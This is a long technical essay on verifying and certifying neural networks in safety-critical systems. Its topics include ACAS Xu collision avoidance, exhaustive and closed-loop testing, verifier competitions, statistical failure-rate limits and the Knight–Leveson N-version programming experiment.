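A network's output depends slightly on the arithmetic of the computer that runs it. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example in which the output must be at least 2.7:

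output = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂)

With x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, so the network passes. A cheap processor might store each number with only six binary digits after the point. If it cuts off the rest, 0.749 becomes 47/64 and 0.498 becomes 31/64. The output then falls to about 2.69, and the same network fails with the same weights.

The errors are far smaller in 32-bit floating point, but they can still matter where two advisories have almost equal scores. Different processors and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the last digit of the sum. Verifiers that assume idealised arithmetic can therefore be wrong about the installed network. Jia and Rinard point out that exhaustive testing avoids this problem if the developer runs the test on the target implementation or an exact simulation of it.

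They timed the test in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, evaluating the inputs in large batches on a workstation. Repeating the test with the flight software, one input at a time, looks practical. Boniol and colleagues timed the original networks on several small embedded computers, and the slowest computer took 514 microseconds per input on average. The ACAS Xu tables have about 90 million entries for each of the five previous advisories, or 449 million in total. At that speed, one computer could test them all in less than three days.

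The compiled program must also give the same output every time it receives the same input. If the installed software splits the work across several processor cores and the order of additions varies between runs, one pass through the inputs does not cover every possible result. The developer should keep the order constant or use integer arithmetic, in which the order makes no difference unless a sum overflows.

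### What happens between grid points

Rounding places every real situation in a cell around one grid point, and the network gives the same output throughout the cell. The cells are fairly large. Directions are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded direction can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. At 56,000 feet, that error shifts the intruder's rounded position about 4,400 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet.

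Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because Julian and others had simulated flights that used the nearest table entry and found the advisories effective. Those simulations tested the table rather than the rounded networks, so a developer would want to repeat them with the networks in place.

At the edge of a cell, a tiny change in a measurement can change the advisory. An intruder direction of 4.4 degrees rounds to 0, while 4.6 degrees rounds to 9. Sensor noise could move the reading back and forth across that edge every second. The previous advisory is one of the inputs, so a good table can reduce repeated switching. The developer can check for abrupt changes with little computation by comparing each cell's recorded output with those of its neighbours and listing every pair where the advisory changes from a strong left to a strong right.

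The alternative to rounding is interpolation, which blends the scores of the surrounding grid points. It gives smoother behaviour but is harder to test. Jeannin and colleagues show that with interpolation, an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. Testing every corner would miss that advisory, a problem that cannot occur with rounding.

Rounding also affects which inputs the developer has to check for a property. Jia and Rinard checked a property that covers intruders at directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. The grid directions in that range are −0.314 and −0.157, and the paper reports checking the 60 grid points that lie within all the property's limits. But a real direction of −0.395 is also within the limits, and it rounds to −0.471, which is outside them. By the paper's own definition, the check should include every grid point that a situation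 covered by the property can round to, which adds at least 30 points. The full run already contains their outputs, so checking them would take almost no time.

Jia and Rinard also suggest using a finer grid than the table's and letting the network fill in the gaps. Doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs would give 27.5 million inputs, which the large network could process in about 28 seconds. But the table has no entries for the new points, so the developer would need another oracle, such as Jeannin's safe regions.

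### Why not use a table?

If a developer can list every input to a network, the developer can also store every output in a table and use the table instead of the network. A table is easier to explain to a regulator.

The usual reason for using a network instead of a lookup table is to save memory, and the amount saved depends on what the table has to store. Jia and Rinard's large network has about 61,700 weights and biases, which take up 247 kB. A table with all five scores for each of its 860,672 inputs would need 17 MB, about 70 times as much. But if the aircraft needs only the final advisory, three bits per entry are enough, and the table shrinks to 323 kB. The network then saves only 76 kB, which hardly justifies the trouble of certifying it.

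Boniol and colleagues reduce the tables much further without introducing any errors. They use a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. Many paths through the chart lead to the same remaining questions, which the diagram stores only once. The diagram's size depends on the order of the questions. For one table, a better order cut it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

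Each of the five original tables takes up 944 MB, and the diagrams that replace them take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The networks are smaller still, at about 0.5 MB per table, but they get many of the turns wrong. The diagrams were also much faster, averaging 7 microseconds instead of 514 on the slowest embedded computer. Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and tested that code on every table entry. This is exhaustive input testing of ordinary software, and reviewing that much generated code by hand would be impractical.

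The diagrams store the chosen advisory but not the scores behind it. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them to pick an advisory. The diagrams therefore work only for a single intruder, and a network that outputs scores still has an advantage when there are more. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the minimum score would take about 15 more bits per entry and make the diagrams substantially larger.

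A hybrid system keeps the network and adds a table of its mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built such systems for simplified horizontal and vertical versions of ACAS X. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and checks the table of mistakes. If it finds no entry, it runs the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however many mistakes the network makes.

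| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a table-only ACAS X needs (a mebibyte, or MiB, is about 5% more than a megabyte), but the simplified versions have far fewer grid points. An ordinary array with one byte per grid point would hold the same advisories in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. At this scale, the hybrids are larger than the tables they replace. Much of the excess comes from how they store the mistakes, and the team estimates that a compact format would bring the vertical system down to about 20 MiB. The hybrid might do better on the full ACAS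 Xu, which they estimate has about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version, but they have not built a hybrid for the full system.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid, from 2021, that also covered the space between grid points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used formal verifiers to try to prove that the network was consistent with the table throughout each box, and stored the table entries for the boxes where the proof failed. They did this for only one pair of speeds and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues set out how a developer could argue for certifying the hybrid under the draft aviation standard for machine learning. They warned that parts of the argument might have to change to fit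 the final standard.

For a single intruder, the decision diagram seems better because it is small, fast and exact. Exhaustive testing of a network is more useful when the software needs scores, or when no one has a complete table and the oracle is a set of properties.

### From single decisions to a whole encounter

Each output of the altitude warning is right or wrong on its own, so the warning is correct for a whole flight if every output is correct. A collision avoidance advisory, however, is good only if the aircraft stay apart over the next minute or two, which depends on how they move and on later advisories. Even if a network satisfies every property about single decisions, its advisories can still lead to a collision. Engineers call a check of single decisions "open-loop" and a check that includes the aircraft's motion "closed-loop".

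Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended the rounding idea to whole encounters with the original 45 networks. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft and searched backwards from collisions:

1. List every collision state, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. Divide these states into small groups.
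2. For each group and each possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states. Discard any state in which the networks would have given a different advisory, since it could not have led to this collision.
4. Repeat for the second before that, and so on.
5. If no earlier states remain, the group is unreachable. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system starts giving advisories, it has found a complete path to a collision.

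Searching backwards saves work because most encounters never come close to a collision. Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees produced 1,267,200 groups to check. If every group is unreachable, the rounded system is safe. If the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay it with the unrounded networks. They repeat the search with finer rounding if the aircraft miss each other in the replay.

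They made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They also checked for collisions only once a second. A failure under these conditions can't be blamed on a difficult test, although passing would not show that the system can cope with noise, delays or a turning intruder.

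The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the unrounded networks. In one case, a fast intruder came into range of a slow aircraft, which began to turn at once but could not get clear in time. In a more worrying case, an intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without ACAS Xu.

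A third collision ended a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before impact, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. Jia and Rinard's grid contains both values, so a developer could look for this fault in an exhaustive test by comparing the network's outputs at the two.

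Bak and Tran then proved safety under narrower conditions, using finer rounding of positions and speeds and restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. It applies only to the rounded system, and those speeds, about 590 to 710 knots, are faster than an airliner normally cruises. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original networks at 964.1. They also proved the rounded system safe for one pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

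Random simulation would have missed much of what the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 collisions on average, mostly between a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. Across 150 million runs, the aircraft's highest speed in any of these collisions was 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the two aircraft were also closing vertically, only about one batch in 14 produced any collisions.

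Replacing the networks with an exact copy of the table might not prevent these collisions. Jeannin and colleagues found a similar case in the airliner table, where the advisory itself created the danger. Bak and Tran ran their search on the networks, so their result does not show whether compression caused the collisions or the networks learned them from the table. A developer could find out by running the same backward search on the table, since the method only requires a way to look up the advisory for each rounded state.

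Researchers have since studied the whole encounter as a separate problem. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed it as a standard benchmark for verification tools, and *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) combines a network verifier with a tool that tracks the aircraft's motion. Relaxing the idealised assumptions is likely to require much more computation. If the intruder could choose among five rates of turn each second, a search going back ten seconds might have to consider up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, manoeuvres for every path it now follows.

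## What can be shown when the inputs cannot all be tested

Some cars brake automatically when a neural network detects a pedestrian in the camera image. Developers cannot test such a network on every possible image, but they have three partial substitutes. A verifier can prove that the network's output stays within limits throughout a region of inputs. Combination testing tries every combination of a few conditions, such as weather and light. Statistical testing runs the network on a random sample of images to calculate how high its failure rate could be.

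### Proving a property over a whole region

The simplest kind of proof uses interval bounds. The verifier calculates the smallest and largest value that each neuron can produce, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU(z) means max(0, z), the rule that the neurons in the altitude network follow. The input x can be any number from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.8.

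Over the whole range, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y is therefore the largest first value minus the smallest second value, 1 − 0 = 1. This is above 0.8, so the proof fails even though the property is true, since y never exceeds 0.5. The bound is too high because it combines x = 1 for the first neuron with x ≤ 0.5 for the second, and x cannot be both.

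The verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the range and analyzing each piece separately. Splitting at 0.5 settles the lower half, but the bound on the upper half is still 1, so the verifier splits that half again.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y | Is y ≤ 0.8 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
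| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |

The last three rows cover every x from 0 to 1, so together they prove the property.

The number of boxes that an input space is cut into can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 16 pieces gives 16⁵ boxes, or about a million, which is more than the 860,672 grid points in Jia and Rinard's exhaustive test. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and cutting each range in half gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, or about 10⁹²⁵.

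A verifier can divide the problem by neuron state instead of by input, with one case where a neuron is active (its sum is positive) and another where it outputs 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula. But *n* undecided neurons produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

In 2017, *Reluplex* made this practical for networks of 300 neurons, when specialised tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Its algorithm searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some neurons to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs those neurons one at a time. It only occasionally splits a neuron into two cases, so it can often ignore most of the neurons.

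Newer tools also reduce the need for splitting by using sloping lines as bounds. For any *a* between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least *a* × z. Applying this to the second neuron gives

y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5)

On the range from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5a. Any *a* of 0.4 or more therefore proves y ≤ 0.8 without splitting. In a large network, the tool searches for a slope for each of thousands of neurons to get the tightest bound.

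### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping bounds and splits when they are not tight enough. It settled 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

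| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | 13,000 each | Ten written safety properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or changes in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
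| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

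The VGGNet16 result also shows that *Bounding the Black Box*'s limit of a few thousand neurons is too low when the region is narrow. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network but left 77 problems unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This does not compare the designs fairly, however, because the people who set the transformer problems removed those that a simple method could prove.

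A developer who relies on a proof also has to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that a property holds usually comes with no evidence to check. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These may be correct, but very few of the problems have known counterexamples, so the set might not expose a tool that wrongly reports success. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of problems designed to make counterexamples hard to find.

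Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This seems especially important for safety-critical use, where a regulator would otherwise have to trust a large, complicated verifier. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, was built largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. It had no incorrect results, but that record covers only these problems.

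Rounding errors also matter when an output is very close to a limit. The organisers had to specify the version of the software that runs the networks to judge such cases consistently. A developer would have to specify the version used on the flight or car computer, or prove the property with enough margin to absorb rounding errors.

### Why "contains a pedestrian" is not a usable property

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of the outputs allowed for them. For ACAS Xu, a developer can give limits on distance, direction and speed. For the braking system, the natural requirement is that the network should report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. But there is no formula for which pixel values show a pedestrian or a runway, and if there were one for pedestrians, the car could use it instead of the network.

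Developers therefore prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image is a whole number from 0 to 255 and can change by at most 1. One proof then covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images, far more than any computer could test. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, so the proof covers only about one in 10⁵⁹³².

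Nearly all the images in the region also look identical to the original. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than 1, and the new image falls outside the region. One set of competition problems covers camera movement by using the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

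Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle from a requested distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools check whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. They have to cover only five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. A developer could use a pedestrian generator in the same way. The proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, and someone would still have to show that those images resemble what the camera records.

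The same difficulty arises with language. A benchmark on chatbot safety turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers and checks whether a classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box that contains several rephrasings of a sentence. The classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of those failures may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

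Robustness proofs also fail for many ordinary images. One competition benchmark uses networks trained to make such proofs easier. The most provable of these classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct for only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8, classified 57.2% correctly, and the proofs for that range covered 35.5%. These figures are far from the failure rates that safety-critical systems require.

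### Testing combinations of conditions

A developer can list the conditions in which the camera has to work, even though nobody can list every image of a pedestrian. Suppose the list has four kinds of weather (clear, rain, snow and fog), four kinds of light (day, dusk, night and low sun) and five ranges of distance. That makes 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 combinations, and the developer can collect or simulate images for each one.

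The number rises quickly as the developer adds more factors:

| Factors | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Weather, light and distance | 80 |
| Also clothing (3 kinds) | 240 |
| Also posture (4 kinds) | 960 |
| Also how much of the person is hidden (3 levels) | 2,880 |
| Also background (4 kinds) | 11,520 |

If 11,520 combinations are too many to test, pairwise testing can cover every pair of conditions with only a few more than 20 tests. It needs at least 20 because the two conditions with the most values, distance (five) and weather (four), form 20 pairs. As with the valve controller, pairwise testing can miss failures that depend on three conditions at once.

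There is some evidence that testing small combinations of conditions works well for ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. They argued that testing all such combinations can be nearly as good as exhaustive testing if each variable has a small set of discrete values. Camera images do not meet this requirement, because the network receives thousands of pixel values rather than the labels the developer gave to the images, such as "night" and "rain".

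Each of the 80 combinations therefore contains an enormous number of images. A network that detects one pedestrian at night in the rain may still miss another who is carrying an umbrella. The developer may also have left out an important factor, such as whether the person is pushing a bicycle. Passing the test proves only that the network worked on the images chosen from each listed combination.

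Checking that the test data cover the combinations of conditions is useful because a million images might include no snowy nights, and the overall accuracy would not reveal the gap. To estimate how often the network fails within a combination, the developer needs many random images from that combination and a statistical analysis of the results.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of demands, where a demand is one input drawn at random from operational use. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the network passes all *n* tests, the developer can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this result unlikely. With the usual 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%:

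(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 failure-free tests, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 3%. If each of the 80 combinations has 100 test images, the developer can make no stronger claim about any one combination, despite running 8,000 tests in total.

The same rule works for a failure rate per hour. The table applies it to the tolerable rates for the three highest design assurance levels in aviation.

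| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | Time with one system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (Level C) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (Level B) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (Level A) | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 years |

Running many copies at once helps, but not enough to reach the target. Even if Rushby's example fleet flew all 10⁷ hours without a failure, it would demonstrate a failure rate no better than 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the target.

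If the software fails once during testing and the developer leaves it unchanged, the required testing rises from 3 × 10⁹ hours to about 4.7 × 10⁹. If the developer fixes the fault, the program is new, and strictly the count restarts from zero. This is a particular problem for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can change every weight.

### The case against testing to one in a billion

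Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated the necessary test times and found them impractical. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly testers have been finding and fixing faults, and found that these still required far too much testing.

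Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another *s* hours is about

t / (t + s)

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to see a billion. Other evidence, such as a good development process or a proof, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up for so much missing testing.

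Faster computers have weakened one part of this argument. If each demand is a separate input to a small network, a computer that runs a million tests a second can run three billion in 50 minutes. The difficulty now is obtaining three billion representative inputs and the correct answer for each. If a person took five seconds to label each image for the pedestrian detector, labelling them all would take about 2,100 working years. A simulator can supply the labels, but the developer has to show that it reproduces even the rare situations in which the network might fail.

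The 3/n rule assumes that the tests reflect the conditions of operation in the right proportions. Suppose the network never fails by day but misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at night. The developer runs 30,000 tests, 1% of them at night, but 30% of the pedestrians the car will meet are out at night. The network has a 74% chance of passing every test, and the developer would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The real rate is 3 in 10,000. If 30% of the tests had been at night, the chance of passing them all would have been about 0.01%.

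The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces a million images in just over nine hours, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. A developer who counted every frame as an independent test would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Recent proposals for statistical certificates

Some researchers hope to get more information from each test. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that a regulator should first set an acceptable failure probability and specify the disturbances that a system has to tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then use a method called RoMA to estimate the failure rate:

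1. Make many slightly altered copies of a correctly classified image.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest score for any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforming them first if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would cross a chosen threshold.

The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. RoMA needs no access to the network's weights and works on large models. It can also estimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in the sample, by extending the curve beyond the observed scores.

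This extrapolation is also its main weakness. Scores can fit a bell curve well in the middle but depart from it in the extreme tail, where a one-in-a-billion failure would lie. Levy and Perl cite tests on ACAS Xu networks in which RoMA came within 1% of the exact failure probability in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is a good result for a fast estimate, but a 1% error is ten million times a target of 10⁻⁹. They acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures, that the scores sometimes do not fit a bell curve, and that the certificate does not apply to unfamiliar inputs.

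The margin for sampling error is a serious obstacle too. They calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is very cautious. To get the margin down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the developer needs

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The simple failure-free rule requires 4.6 × 10⁹ tests for the same confidence, about 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system to illustrate how certification would work, but do not report a measured failure rate for it.

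In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose checking individual outputs while the system is running. Their monitor makes small random changes to each input and counts how often the network gives the same answer. If the count is below a threshold, the monitor flags the output for a person to examine. They set the threshold using ordinary images and images they had altered to fool the network.

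The monitor is good at detecting unstable answers, but a network can also be consistently wrong. If the network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, it may miss the same pedestrian in every altered copy of the input, and the monitor would accept the answer. Emergency braking also leaves no time to consult a person, so the car would need a safe automatic response to a flagged output.

None of these proposals is yet an accepted route to certification at the highest levels. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) and concluded that no certification method for machine learning existed. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still called for significant advances in assurance and certification.

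### Dividing the burden between two versions

A second version appears to offer a way around the limit on testing. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either of them reports a pedestrian. It then misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do. If their failures are statistically independent, the probability of this is the product of their separate failure probabilities:

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂

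To reach 10⁻⁹ per demand, each version needs a failure probability of √10⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. By the 3/n rule, the developer can demonstrate this with about 95,000 failure-free demands per version, compared with three billion for a version used alone. At five seconds an image, one person would need about 130 hours to label 95,000 images and 2,100 working years to label three billion.

The exact number of demands depends on the design and the confidence required. Each version's limit holds with 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is about 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 117,000 demands per version. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails whenever any two versions fail together. There are three possible pairs, so each version needs about 164,000 demands.

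These savings depend entirely on the versions failing independently. Experiments with separately written programs have cast doubt on that assumption. If the second version failed on even one in 1,000 of the demands that the first version failed on, both would fail on about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of all demands, 30 times the target.

Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing cannot establish independence at this level either. To show directly that both versions fail together on fewer than one demand in a billion, the developer would have to test the pair on three billion demands.

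## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Two pedestrian detectors tested on 95,000 demands each can replace one tested on three billion only if the two fail independently. Engineers hoped to get this independence in ordinary software by having teams write the versions without contact with each other. Experiments since the 1980s have found that such programs fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, apparently mainly because some inputs are hard for every team.

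### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. They adapted it from hardware, where a voter can protect a system when one of three identical units breaks down. Identical copies of a program don't protect against a fault in the program, because every copy contains it. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two navigation units running identical software. The same numeric overflow shut down the backup unit and then the active one, and the rocket was lost.

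In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating, and a voter selects the majority output. The method relies on what Avizienis called a conjecture, that programs written by teams working independently are unlikely to produce similar errors at the same moment.

Supporters also expected to save money on testing. Knight and Leveson (1986) describe several of the supporters' arguments in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. A developer could test two versions on a huge number of inputs without an oracle, accepting any output on which they agreed. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail from hobbyists. These arguments all depend on two programs rarely failing on the same input.

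Separately written programs were already in use. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. A comparison monitor withheld the output when the two disagreed by more than a set tolerance, and disconnected the system if the disagreement lasted. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

### The 1986 experiment

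John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption. They gave 27 students the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 were at the University of California, Irvine. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false outputs, including intermediate results.

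The students programmed alone and had 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared every output with that of a carefully checked reference program. They counted any wrong output or crash as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation, because a real system would receive an unusual radar event only about every ten minutes.

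The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on about 1% of inputs. The average was 702 failures in a million. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

This makes 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Some coincident failures would occur by chance even if the programs were independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If program *i* fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that none fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

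P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the measured failure rates, the expected number of coincident failures in a million tests is about 127, the figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives. The test statistic measures how far the observed number *K* lies from the expected number, in standard deviations:

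z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Knight and Leveson got 100.5.

Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect them to share about 0.3 failures.

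The calculation with two pedestrian detectors does not hold if the second detector fails on even one in 1,000 of the demands on which the first fails. According to the published counts, when one of the 27 programs failed, any other had about a one in 54 chance of failing too.

Majority voting still helped. Averaged over every possible group of three programs, a two-out-of-three vote fails on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1.1 inputs in a million, a more than 600-fold improvement. No more than eight programs failed on the same input, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson said that using more programs might achieve the required reliability, provided the calculation allows for coincident failures.

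### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees differ by less than 0.000005, so a comparison with limited precision can treat them as equal. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero at one of the points and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line.

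Programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

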